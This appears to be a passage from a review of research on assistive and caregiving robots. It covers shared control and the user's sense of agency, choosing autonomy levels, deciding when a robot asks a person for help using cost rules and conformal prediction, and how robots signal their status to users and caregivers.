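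After the second grasp of each pair, participants rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." Scores on all four fell as the robot's share rose. Most of the fall occurred in the middle of the range, and scores did not differ reliably between shares of 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1. The arm also took shorter paths when the robot had a larger share, so the grasps that felt most like a person's own tended to be the least efficient. The correlation between agency scores and path length was 0.52, a clear tendency with many exceptions. Some grasps in which the robot had a high share were close to the shortest possible path and still scored above the neutral point for agency.

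Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor part of the sense of agency as it works, by measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm takes. Suppose a person pushes the joystick straight ahead while the software proposes a direction 60 degrees to the left at the same speed. If the two share control equally, the arm moves 30 degrees to the left of the person's command. If the software's proposal is only 10 degrees to the left, the disagreement is 5 degrees, which the person may never notice. In the study, larger angles were associated with low agency scores. Limiting this angle might therefore protect the sense of agency better than limiting the robot's share of control.

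The measure assumes that people expect the arm to follow the joystick. That assumption may be wrong for a user with a tremor. The arm's smoothed movement may match the user's intention more closely than the jerky joystick input does, so the user could feel a strong sense of agency even when the angle between the two is large. Collier and colleagues warn that their findings do not carry over directly to people with disabilities.

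In the second part, participants controlled the robot's share themselves with a dial. They picked up a thin water bottle and a golf ball on a tee, four times each. The dial started at 0.5 every time, and a monitor showed the current setting. The researchers had told participants that speed did not matter.

The average share was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 per cent of the 192 trials, around 1 (nearly full help) in 20.3 per cent and at 0 (no help) in 4.7 per cent. People chose nearly full help about four times as often as none, although full help had scored among the lowest for agency. A lower sense of agency did not necessarily mean dislike, at least for people with steady hands picking up a golf ball in a laboratory. The cluster around 0.5 may not reflect a preference, because the dial started there, as Collier and colleagues acknowledge.

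Participants rarely changed the setting during a grasp, and the researchers suspect that attending to the dial while steering was too much work. Participants left it alone throughout two-thirds of trials, and in only 15.6 per cent did they make a change that the researchers counted as large enough to notice. The 15.6 per cent may be an undercount, because the researchers required a standard deviation of at least 0.1 over the trial. A change of 0.2 reaches that threshold only if it comes halfway through the grasp. The same change made a tenth of the way through gives 0.06.

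### Who programs the robot, and who steers it

Yang and colleagues surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, 18 of them women, about four versions of the Stretch home robot. Participants did not use a robot, but watched a video, read a description of each version, and answered six questions about how much control, responsibility and choice they would feel. The researchers used the answers to build a statistical model that estimates the sense of agency on a scale from 1 to 5.

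| Version of the robot | Estimated sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts autonomously, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts autonomously, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A remote professional steers it | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

The robot steered by a remote professional has almost no autonomy by the usual scales, but it scored as low as the fully autonomous one. For the user, being helped by a robot that a stranger steers is much the same as being helped by one that a stranger programmed. A recommendation to lower autonomy by calling in a remote operator would therefore not increase the user's sense of control unless the user trusts the operator. Participants also said they would feel more responsible for what the robot did if they had chosen to buy it.

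Yang and colleagues conclude that letting users program a robot preserves their sense of agency while it acts autonomously. This is less certain because the descriptions of the robots differed in more than whether the user taught them. In the description of the user-taught robot, the user could take over with a controller whenever its behaviour was unsatisfactory. The description of the fully autonomous robot included no such controller, and the robot might start some chores without a command. The user-taught robot's higher score may come from the teaching, the chance to take over, or the absence of uninvited chores.

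In the second half of the survey, people ranked the four versions for particular tasks. Yang and colleagues analysed six tasks after dropping two that had confused participants.

For watering plants and fetching the mail, the two autonomous versions were the most popular. Over 90 per cent of those who stressed the low risk in their written answers ranked one of them first. More than a third of participants worried about security or trust, for example because a remote operator might see their address on a parcel. For feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother, most people wanted to steer the robot themselves, but they disagreed on the second choice. Some preferred a remote professional to an autonomous robot because they wanted a person to keep their mother company. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching prescribed medicine after surgery, participants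 overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves, and the fully autonomous version came last.

People wanted the most control where a mistake would do the most harm. This is a problem for assistive robots because a person recovering from surgery may steer badly, and some participants rated the robot they would steer lower because they doubted their own skill. But people who want control over a medicine may not want to move the gripper themselves. A user could check the label and approve the bottle while the robot carries it, but the survey did not offer this option.

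### People who would depend on the robot

Studies with people who have motor impairments are smaller and mostly older, but they test the people for whom the robots are meant. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) examined what people with mobility impairments wanted from a feeding robot. According to Collier and colleagues, participants tended to prefer arrangements that took more effort but gave them more control. Ratings also varied with the degree of impairment, and those from people with milder limitations were associated with higher expectations of how well the robot should perform. A level of autonomy that satisfies one user may therefore disappoint another who can do more alone.

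*Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports on a seven-day study in the home of Henry Evans, then 62, who cannot speak and has quadriplegia after a brainstem stroke. He steered a Stretch robot by tilting his head, using a motion sensor on a chin strap, and switched modes by clicking a mouse button with his left thumb. For grasping, he could turn on Driver Assistance, which lines the gripper up with the nearest object.

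The function scales the robot's command by the software's confidence about which object the user wants, then adds it to the user's command. Each object receives a score of 1 / (1 + 5d), where d is its distance from the gripper in metres, and confidence is the gap between the two highest scores. With one cup 0.1 metres away and another 0.5 metres away, the scores are 0.67 and 0.29, so the robot's command has a weight of 0.38. If the gripper is halfway between the cups, the weight is zero and the robot does not help. The software can turn the robot's base and raise or lower the arm, but only the user can drive the robot forward, extend the arm or rotate the wrist. The software cuts the robot's contribution to a fifth on whichever joint he is moving.

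Evans did three tasks with and without this help. The help cut the time to fetch a drink can about 3 metres away by 70 per cent, or nearly 8 minutes, and the time to remove a soiled towel by 46 per cent. Clearing away two cups took almost the same time either way, but without help he knocked one over. His ratings of mental demand and effort each fell by 4 points on a 7-point scale. He also agreed or strongly agreed that he felt in control and that he preferred the help to steering alone.

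This is the best evidence that an assistive robot can do much more without making its user feel pushed aside. It comes from one man with long experience of research robots, who did each task once in each condition. The approach probably worked because the software took over the part he found hardest, judging depth from across the room, and let him decide whether and when the hand closed in on the object.

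At the end of the week, Evans said the system's largest limitation was its lack of other autonomous routines. He suggested programming them on a screen and starting them by voice or head movement. Padmanabha and colleagues write that his needs vary with the time of day. When he is resting without a screen, he may want to direct the robot himself to wipe his face or scratch an itch. Once his caregiver has set up his computer, he could click to start a repetitive job such as switching off lights.

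*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes feeding robots that researchers have taken into homes, offices and cafeterias. One of them, FEAST, lets users say or type what they want changed, and a language model turns the request into changes in the robot's program. Users can therefore shape the robot's autonomous behaviour without writing code, much like the owner who teaches the robot in the survey by Yang and colleagues.

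Long-term evidence is still limited. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), which describes a robot that people control through muscle signals, notes that researchers have deployed relatively few systems for repeated use at home. Longer studies matter because preferences may change with practice. Over his week, Evans cut the time for one daily task by 47 per cent, and his rating of mental demand fell from 6 on the first two days to 2 on the last. A level of autonomy that suited him on the first day would probably have given him too much help by the end of the week.

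### What caregivers want

A caregiver who supervises the robot has other things to do. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues, 2021), 20 people played the caregiver. Their average age was 29, and most had a technical background. From another room, they operated a robot with a screen and camera in a mock apartment, where a small humanoid robot stood in for the older resident. In one condition, they steered the robot, and it slowed near obstacles. In the other, they picked a destination on a map and the robot drove itself there, but they could take over at any time.

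The simple task was to find the resident, exchange greetings and return. The complex task was an inspection that included checking the front door and kitchen tap and looking for fall hazards on the floor. Participants rated each drive from 1 to 5.

| | Simple task, steering | Simple task, self-driving | Complex task, steering | Complex task, self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own success | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
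| Mental demand | 2.00 | 1.53 | 2.25 | 2.21 |
| Frustration | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| Confidence in using the system | 4.00 | 4.53 | 4.15 | 4.00 |
| Completed every step | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Caregivers felt better about the work when the robot drove itself in the simple task and when they steered it in the complex one. Olatunji and colleagues conclude that lower automation improved performance when the task was complex. The completion counts do not support this. They hardly differ between the two conditions, and the small differences go the other way in both tasks. In both conditions, more than half of the caregivers failed to notice an object that the researchers had placed on the floor as a fall hazard.

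Twelve of the 20 participants switched from letting the robot drive itself to steering it, three in the simple task and nine in the complex one. Some wanted to look at something more closely. Others took over because the robot was stuck, because they feared a collision, or because they couldn't tell what it was doing. Six went back to self-driving once they had dealt with the problem, and the other six kept alternating until the end. Olatunji and colleagues suspect that the effort of switching added to the participants' frustration.

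*Levels of automation in a robot assistant for elder care* (Gutman, 2021) reports a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel in which 14 healthy people, on average about 70 years old, set a table with a robotic arm. At the high level of automation, the arm laid out everything itself and the person could only start or stop it. At the low level, it asked which item to bring next and waited for an answer. The job took 159 seconds on average at the high level and 239 at the low level. The person was active for under 2 seconds at the high level and about 31 at the low level.

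The Ben-Gurion researchers see one advantage in the slower version, because older people who stop doing daily tasks may lose the ability to do them. Each participant tried only one of the two levels, so the study can't show which they would have chosen. In a second study, 21 people aged 70 to 86 cleared a table with the robot at three levels of autonomy. Gutman then concluded that older adults are best served when the robot helps them but they still take part in the task.

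In a third study, 80 students stood in for caregivers. They assembled coloured cubes that a robotic arm brought them, and some had to solve a sliding-block puzzle at the same time. The robot chose the next cube at the high level of automation, and the student chose it at the low level. Gutman reports that students who also had the puzzle preferred more automation, which let them divide their attention better.

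These studies suggest that caregivers and users may want different levels of autonomy from the robot. A busy caregiver benefits when the robot asks fewer questions, while a user may value being asked. For example, a feeding robot that waits for a yes before each bite may keep the caregiver within earshot for half an hour, but it gives the user a say over what she eats. However, none of the studies asked a real caregiver and a real user of the same robot to choose, and all the caregivers were stand-ins. The stand-ins also did not always want more autonomy, since many wanted to steer the robot themselves when they had to inspect a home.

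Bhattacharjee (2019), in *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems*, interviewed or observed five potential users and five caregivers in an assisted-living community, along with 15 experts. In the resulting framework, feeding is a service that the people at the table share. Users and caregivers can often both have what they need if the robot does the moving and the user makes the decisions.

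### Default, offer or automatic change

A recommended autonomy level can be the default until somebody changes it, the robot can offer it and wait for approval, or the software can switch to it automatically.

The dial often stayed at 0.5, which suggests that defaults have great influence. Whoever sets the default may in practice be choosing the level, so the user should help set it and review it after the first week or so. An offer leaves the choice to the user but takes attention each time. Evans had one button and already used four click patterns to change modes, so every further question would have meant more clicking. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the same concern. It aims to learn how people with paralysis want a robot to behave, including how often it should notify them, while reducing the work of answering.

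The main argument for changing the level automatically is that adjusting it adds work when the user is already busy steering. A user can welcome automatic adjustment, as one did with Driver Assistance, whose weight changes continuously during a reach without his input. However, he had turned Driver Assistance on himself, and it could not move the hand towards the object.

The case against automatic change is strongest when the software misreads the person's goal. The operators of the disaster robot described earlier fought the software for control when it mistook a detour for a failure. Gradual changes carry the opposite risk, that users may not object because they don't notice them. If most people miss a difference of 0.1, software could raise the robot's share of control from 0.3 to 0.7 in four steps without the user realising how much had changed. The system should therefore announce the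 level in some way, even when the change feels smooth.

The best way depends on whether the change affects only how the robot moves or also who decides, and on how much harm a mistake would do. The evidence supports roughly the following, though only tentatively for people with severe impairments.

| Task | Sensible starting point | How autonomy should increase |
|---|---|---|
| Watering plants, fetching the mail | The robot works alone, on a routine the user has taught or approved | By default |
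| Lining up a gripper, keeping a wheelchair centred in a doorway | The user sets the pace and the robot corrects the course | Automatically, once the user has turned the help on |
| Setting or clearing a table | The user chooses and the robot fetches | By offer, so that the user can stay active |
| Eating | The user chooses the food and the moment, and the robot moves the fork | By offer, or automatically within limits the user has set |
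| Medicines, food for someone with allergies | The user or a trusted person approves each item | By offer, every time |

A robot that times bites automatically can still stay within limits set by the user. In *WAFFLE* (2025), software uses wearable sensors to predict when a person is ready for the next bite, and the user picks a threshold that determines how assertive the robot is. If the software estimates a 70 per cent chance that the person is ready, the fork advances at a threshold of 60 per cent but waits at 80. The user makes one decision before the meal instead of one for every bite. The researchers tested the method with 15 people without motor impairments and then with two people who had them, so it is still unclear how well such a threshold suits users over many meals.

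A caregiver's workload can be a good reason to recommend more autonomy, but a poor reason to raise the level automatically, because the user would give up control to save the caregiver time. The robot should instead offer the user the change and tell them whose time it would save.

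## When should the robot ask a person for help?

A feeding robot that asks before every movement wears out the person it feeds, and one that never asks will sometimes drop the food or bring the wrong thing. The robot should ask when going on alone has a higher expected cost than asking. Working this out takes four numbers:

- p is the chance that the robot fails if it goes on alone.
- F is the cost of a failure.
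- A is the cost of asking, which is mostly somebody's time and attention.
- q is the chance that the task succeeds once somebody has helped.

Going on alone has an expected cost of p·F. Asking costs A every time, and the task still fails with probability 1 − q, which adds (1 − q)·F. So the robot should ask when

p·F > A + (1 − q)·F

or, after dividing both sides by F, when

p > A/F + (1 − q)

Suppose the robot is about to spear a slice of banana. Dropping it carries a penalty of 10 units, asking the user carries a penalty of 1, and the user's advice leads to success 95 per cent of the time. The robot should then ask if its chance of failing alone is above a threshold of 1/10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If that chance is 30 per cent, the average penalty is 3 units for going on alone and 1.5 for asking, so the robot should ask. If it is 10 per cent, the average penalty for going on alone falls to 1 unit,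 so the robot should proceed without asking.

The threshold depends heavily on the state of the helper:

| Helper and task | F | A | q | Ask when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive helper | 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Busy helper, for whom an interruption costs more | 10 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Tired helper, who makes more mistakes | 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Busy and tired helper | 10 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
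| Attentive helper, serious failure | 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

When the helper is busy and tired, the rule has the robot go ahead even if it drops nearly half the slices. That is acceptable for banana but not for anything dangerous. If a failure carries a penalty of 100 units, the threshold with the same helper is 0.23, so the rule would let the robot take a 20 per cent risk of serious harm because the helper is hardly more reliable. The rule is flawed because it compares only going ahead with asking for help. A robot can usually stop as well, and when both it and the helper are unreliable, stopping often carries the lowest penalty of the three.

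The same arithmetic helps to decide whom to ask. Suppose asking the user counts as 1 unit of burden and her answer works 80 per cent of the time, while fetching the caregiver from the next room counts as 3 units and works 98 per cent of the time. If a failure counts as 10 units, the expected total is 3 for asking the user and 3.2 for asking the caregiver. If a failure counts as 50 units, the totals are 11 and 4, so the robot should call the caregiver. This comparison applies only to questions that both people can answer, and not to those that only the user can answer, such as whether she wants potato.

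The rule also applies only where the robot has permission to continue on its own. If the authorised level requires approval before the robot moves the fork the last few centimetres, the robot must ask, however small p is.

The main difficulty in practice is that nobody knows the four numbers. Researchers have mostly studied them one at a time, starting with the robot's chance of being wrong.

### Conformal prediction

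A language model can be very confident in a wrong answer, so its confidence is a poor estimate of p. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in robots that use a language model to plan their next action. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

Their method, KnowNo, relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a model's past performance to decide how many of its suggestions to take seriously. It works as follows:

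1. The researchers collect typical situations and label each with the right action. This is the calibration set, and theirs contained 400 situations.
2. In each situation, the language model writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each of the five.
3. For each situation, the software subtracts the model's confidence in the right action from 1. A high score means the model had little faith in the action that was in fact right.
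4. The software sorts the 400 scores and takes a cut-off that matches the desired success rate. For 85 per cent, this is the 341st score from the bottom. If that score is 0.8, the model gave the right action a confidence of at least 0.2 in 341 of the 400 situations.
5. In a new situation, the software keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.2. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose among them.

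Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, with the rest spread over the other options. Both bowls pass the cut-off of 0.2, so the robot asks which one. If the metal bowl were in the cupboard, the plastic one might get 0.90, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

Tasks with several steps need more care because errors add up. A robot that is right 95 per cent of the time at each step completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a sequence of steps as one example and score it by the step at which the model had the least confidence in the right action, so that the 85 per cent applies to the complete task.

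### What the guarantee covers

The 400 calibration situations might by chance be unusually easy, which would make the cut-off too lenient. Ren and colleagues therefore aim for a slightly higher success rate than they promise. With 400 situations, they aim for about 89 per cent so that they can promise 85 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The guarantee is that the robot will choose the right action in at least 85 per cent of new situations, including those in which a person makes the choice. It holds even if the language model is bad, because a bad model leaves more options above the cut-off and the robot asks for help more often.

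It also rests on four conditions, all of which can fail in a home:

| Condition | What could break it |
|---|---|
| New situations come from the same mix as the calibration set | The user moves house, her illness changes what she asks for, or a visitor starts giving the orders |
| The person chooses correctly when asked | A tired caregiver taps the first answer on the screen |
| The language model receives a correct description of the scene | The camera misses the second bowl |
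| The robot can carry out the chosen action | The bowl slips out of the gripper |

Replacing the language model with a newer version also calls for a new calibration, because the old scores describe the old model.

Even when all the conditions hold, the 85 per cent target is an average over situations. If a tenth of the user's requests concern medicines, a robot that is right about 22 per cent of those and 92 per cent of everything else still meets it. Tasks with serious consequences therefore need their own calibration set and a stricter target. Conformal prediction accounts for how serious a failure would be only if somebody sets the targets with that in mind.

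The 15 per cent of failures that this target allows is also different from the threshold of 0.15 in the banana example, which determines when a question is worth asking in one situation. The conformal target limits how often the robot ends up with the wrong action over many situations, after it has asked all its questions.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent. The robot chose the right action in 87 per cent of trials but completed the task in only 76 per cent, because it sometimes failed to carry out an action it had chosen correctly. It asked for help in 67 per cent of trials. Without help, it chose correctly in 62 per cent of trials and completed the task in 51 per cent. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, with a target of 75 per cent. It met the target but asked for help at 58 per cent of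 steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of trials.

At that rate, the robot would ask about 17 questions during a 30-bite meal. The researchers filled their tests with ambiguous instructions, so an ordinary dinner would probably need fewer. Still, a guarantee that covers only the robot's success does not limit how often it asks for help.

### Uncertainty about what the person wants

Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) added such a limit in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* and applied the approach to robots that must guess a person's wishes. In their main example, a person is sorting objects into three bins, for vegetables, toys and orange objects, and the robot has to work out where a carrot should go. Its prediction model gives the vegetable bin a probability of 0.55, the orange bin 0.37 and the toy bin 0.08. After the software adjusts these figures,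 two options stand at 0.51 and 0.39, both above the cut-off of 0.38, so the robot asks. The answer is the orange bin, so the robot's best guess would have been wrong.

The method avoids questions whose answers would not change what the robot does. If the model splits its probability between "vegetables" and "produce" as the label for a bin, the carrot goes into the same bin either way, so the software adds the two probabilities and the robot continues without asking. Similarly, a feeding robot does not need to ask whether the woman wants potato because she likes it or because the beans have gone cold.

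A user can also set two limits at once, for example at most 20 per cent failures and questions in at most 10 per cent of tasks. The software then tries 10,000 combinations of the cut-off and a second setting, the temperature, which makes the prediction model's probabilities more even or more lopsided. It keeps the combinations for which 400 calibration examples give strong statistical evidence that both limits will hold. Sometimes no combination passes because the model is too weak to meet both limits. The user then learns, before the robot arrives in the home, that they have to accept more failures or more questions.

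In tasks with several steps, the limit on questions is looser. One wrong action can put the robot in a situation unlike any in the calibration set, where it may ask more often than planned. The guaranteed limit on questions is then the sum of the two limits the user chose, so a user who chose 20 and 10 per cent could face questions in up to 30 per cent of tasks.

The preprint of the study compares the method with KnowNo in four tests:

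| Test | Tasks with a question, KnowNo | Tasks with a question, new method | Right plan, KnowNo and new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cars in narrow hallways | 58% | 27% | 87% and 86% |
| Simulated robot accompanying a person around a home | 58% | 0% | 88% and 86% |
| Real arm sorting household objects | 98% | 87% | 75% and 76% |
| Two real arms sorting household objects | 93% | 85% | 75% and 75% |

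In the published version, Lidard and colleagues claim a reduction in help of 8 to 58 per cent. These figures match the smallest and largest differences in the table, which are in percentage points. The large reductions come from simulations in which the people were also simulated. With real arms, the robot still asked for help in more than four out of five tasks. In the simulated home, the new method got fewer individual steps right, 90 per cent against 95, so it avoided some questions by tolerating more small errors.

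Improving the robot's prediction model may reduce how often it asks for help more than improving its rule for asking. In the hallway test, the robot asked in 27 per cent of tasks with the weakest of three models, in 4 per cent with a better one and never with the best. Its success rate stayed the same or rose as the models improved.

The method assumes that the person's possible wishes form a fixed list and that the person can tell the robot which one is right. Neither assumption is certain to hold in assistive care. Someone with dementia may not remember what the robot is asking about, and someone who answers by head movements can choose from a short list but cannot easily say that none of the options fits.

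### What a question costs the user

Limiting the number of questions treats all questions as equally tiring. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the burden of each question a feeding robot might ask. The robot could spear food in six ways, combining three fork tilts with two rotations. Different foods need different methods, such as a firm push with the tines across the length of a carrot, or a tilted fork for a soft slice of banana. The software learned from its own successes and failures, and it could also ask the user which method to use.

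To find out how tiring such questions are, the researchers ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 89 people without them, and 3 occupational therapists who restricted their arm movement to imitate the effects of a stroke. For about an hour and a half, participants answered questions from an imaginary robot. They had to name a food in a picture, draw a box around a strawberry, or explain why the robot had failed to pick up a piece of melon, for example. The questions came every minute or every two minutes, and in some rounds participants also had to add numbers or transcribe a video. After every question, they rated how demanding it had been.

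On a scale from 0 to 1, the average workload was 0.40 for the people with mobility limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference is statistically clear but small compared with the spread of the ratings, which was nearly 0.3 in both groups.

From these ratings, Banerjee and colleagues built a model that predicts workload from the kind and timing of the questions, with no need for sensors on the body. The robot asks when

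G > w · predicted workload

where w is a factor set by the designers and G measures how much the robot might lose by trusting its own choice. To find G, the software takes an optimistic estimate for the second-best way of spearing the food and subtracts a pessimistic estimate for the best one.

Suppose the best way of spearing a banana slice seems to work 70 per cent of the time, give or take 20 points, and the second-best 60 per cent, give or take 30. The low estimate for the best is 0.5 and the high estimate for the second-best is 0.9, so G is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With w = 1 and a predicted workload of 0.3, the robot asks for help. For a familiar carrot, the figures might be 90 and 50 per cent, each give or take 5 points. G is then 0.55 − 0.85 = −0.3, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

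Nineteen people then tried a real robot arm with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. Eighteen had no mobility limitations, and one was a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis. Each plate held three pieces of food, and the robot had three attempts at each piece.

| Per plate of three pieces | Never asks | Asks selectively | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces picked up | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Questions | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
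| Mental burden afterwards, from 1 to 5 | 1.24 | 2.26 | 3.03 |
| Robot's success as rated by the user, from 1 to 5 | 3.03 | 4.06 | 4.67 |

The selective robot mostly asked for help with the banana and handled the carrot and melon by itself. It picked up 26 per cent more pieces than the robot that never asked, and workload rose about half as much as it did with the robot that always asked.

Whether selective asking is best depends on how bad a question is compared with a dropped piece of food. Moving from no questions to selective questions prevents 0.53 drops and adds 1.74 questions, so under the cost rule it is worthwhile if a question is less than about 30 per cent as bad as a drop. Moving from selective to constant questions prevents another 0.15 drops and adds 1.26 questions, which is worthwhile only if a question is less than about 12 per cent as bad as a drop. If a question is a tenth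 as bad as a failure, as in the banana example, the robot that always asks would do slightly better than the one that asks selectively.

The participant with multiple sclerosis found all three versions undemanding. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because the questions were simple and this person often asks others for help in daily life. The workload model, however, can make the robot ask such users less often. In a simulation, a robot using the model based on people without limitations asked about 87 per cent of foods. With the model based on people with mobility limitations and the therapists, it asked about 33 per cent, and its success per attempt fell from 0.67 to 0.34. A robot whose model treats disabled users as more easily tired may not ask them questions they would gladly answer, and may feed them less successfully as a result. It would be better to start from an average and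 adjust it to the individual.

The model used for the participant with multiple sclerosis was also simpler than the idea behind it. It included only one ten-second step of history and started from a fixed workload, so it treated every question as equally burdensome. A robot would need a longer history to detect that someone has had enough of its questions after twenty minutes of dinner.

### Whether help will do any good

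Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the user knows the best way to spear each food, but helpers are often less reliable. For example, the glare that stopped the robot may also blind a remote operator who sees the kitchen through the robot's camera, so q can be lowest when p is highest.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) made the usefulness of help a factor in deciding when to ask for it. Their robot was a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot exploring an outdoor area, so the evidence comes from outside assistive care. When the robot got stuck or went round in circles, a supervisor could place a point on a map to guide it out.

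The researchers trained a neural network on 134 recorded drives by a simulated robot. The network learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after human help. It also learned from rewards when to send an alert. An alert earned between 6 and 11 points if help followed and the robot then explored new ground. It lost a point if the help achieved nothing, or if nobody helped and the robot managed anyway. The rewards included no penalty for taking up the supervisor's attention when the help worked, so they did not directly teach the network to avoid interrupting a busy person.

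Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised the real robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking whether it had labelled objects correctly in its pictures. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the remaining session, the trained network decided when to send alerts.

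| Per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that led to useful help | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Most of the alerts that the network eliminated were ones that did not lead to useful help. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that these fell from 9 per session with the fixed rule to 4 with the network, while alerts that led to useful help fell from about 8 to 7. Neither trust nor people's ratings of how useful the alerts were differed significantly among the three conditions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule was easy to understand because it went off when the robot had visibly stopped.

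The rise from 0.47 to 0.63 probably overstates the improvement, because fewer alerts gave each one more time to succeed. An alert counted as successful if the supervisor stepped in and the robot made progress before the next alert or the end of the session. In a ten-minute session, 17 alerts leave about 35 seconds each on average, and 10.7 alerts leave about 56 seconds. The larger explored area does not have this problem, so it is the stronger result. In a separate simulation, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without human help, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

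Workload was highest when the robot sent no alerts and supervisors had to keep checking on it. Several said that alerts let them concentrate on their other task. The cost rule counts the burden of answering a question but not the effort of watching a robot that might need help without alerting anyone. A caregiver who trusts the robot to call her can make a sandwich in the next room. If she can't trust it, she has to stand in the doorway and watch, even when it doesn't call.

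The approach will not transfer directly to assistive robots. Explored area is a convenient measure of progress, but a meal has no equivalent, and a pause in eating may mean that the user is enjoying a conversation. The helpers in training were also simulated and answered immediately. A robot that learns whose help is useful may stop asking a user who speaks slowly or often changes her mind. It might feed her more efficiently, but she would lose her say over the meal. The robot should therefore use estimates of usefulness to decide when to ask for technical help, such as how to free a stuck wheel, but not when to ask what the user wants.

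### Trouble in the middle of a movement

A robot that chose the right action can still fail while carrying it out. This is why the robot in the office kitchen chose correctly in 87 per cent of cases but completed only 76 per cent of tasks. Lidard and colleagues found a similar gap in the test with two real arms, with the right plan in 75 per cent of cases and successful execution in 67 per cent of the 30 they tried. Asking a person before the movement starts cannot prevent such failures.

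Some robots have no good moment to ask for help before they act. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without first writing a list of options, so KnowNo has nothing to choose from. The request for help has to come instead from a failure detector, software that monitors the movement and raises an alert when it seems to be going wrong. The fixed rule on the walking robot is a very simple failure detector, and the position check described earlier, which compared a robot's real position with simulated ones every second, is a more refined one.

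Conformal prediction can also set the alarm level of a detector that scores each moment of a movement by how unusual it looks. The designers record 100 successful movements, note the highest score in each, and set the alarm at the 96th of these scores, counting from the lowest. On average, at most 5 per cent of future successful movements will then cause a false alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. This limit on false alarms does not show how many failures the detector will catch, or how early.

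How early the robot asks for help matters most when it is close to someone's body. For example, a fork 30 centimetres from the user's mouth, moving at 10 centimetres per second, arrives in 3 seconds. If the detector needs 1 second of odd movement before it reacts and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop, people have 1.8 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and respond. The user might manage to say "stop", but a caregiver in the next room would not arrive in time. A detector with the 12-second delay of the fixed rule would react long after the fork had reached the user's mouth.

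Designers can gain time by making the detector more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. Near the face, the arm is safer if it stops as soon as the detector reacts and then asks for help, provided it can hold still safely if no answer comes. A false alarm then makes the user wait a few seconds, and the person who answers no longer has to respond before the fork reaches the user's face.

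## How should the robot announce its level and alert a supervisor?

A robot should continuously display its current level of autonomy so that anyone nearby can check it by looking or listening. When someone needs to act, the robot should interrupt them with an alert. The display and the alert need to be separate signals because a caregiver will soon stop getting up for a feeding arm that beeps at every change of level, and nobody in the next room will notice a fault reported only on the arm's own screen.

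### The standing display

The woman at dinner can learn why the fork isn't moving from a short text or recorded voice message, such as "Waiting for your yes" or "Stopped, fault". The display should show who is controlling the movement and what would make the robot move next. Knowing what would make it move matters most to somebody who can't lean away.

The display has to take its information from the controller that drives the motors. If it takes it from the program that recommends levels, it will show the recommendation even when the controller hasn't followed it. This can cause mode confusion, a false belief about which level the robot is in. A copy of the display on the caregiver's phone also needs to show clearly when the connection is lost, because a frozen screen can look the same as one reporting that the robot is fine. In blended control, three labels ("you steer", "shared steering",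 "robot steers") are probably enough, with a spoken announcement only when the label changes. A number for the robot's share of control would flicker too much to be useful.

In *User-Centered Feedback Design in Person-following Robots for Older Adults*, Olatunji, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2021) studied how much status information people want and how often. Their robot followed an older person down a 40-metre corridor, so the person usually couldn't see it. All 13 participants in the first experiment wanted the robot to announce what it was doing. Only five also wanted the reason, and three wanted to hear what it would do next. In the second experiment, ten of 12 participants preferred a voice to beeps. Most of the 12 also preferred hearing the status repeatedly ("following, following") to hearing it only at the start and end, and most of those who did wanted it every 5 seconds.

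The researchers then compared ten people who heard this spoken status with ten who did not. Those who heard it interrupted less to ask what the robot was doing but looked back at it just as often, about three times each, so the voice apparently did not replace checking by eye.

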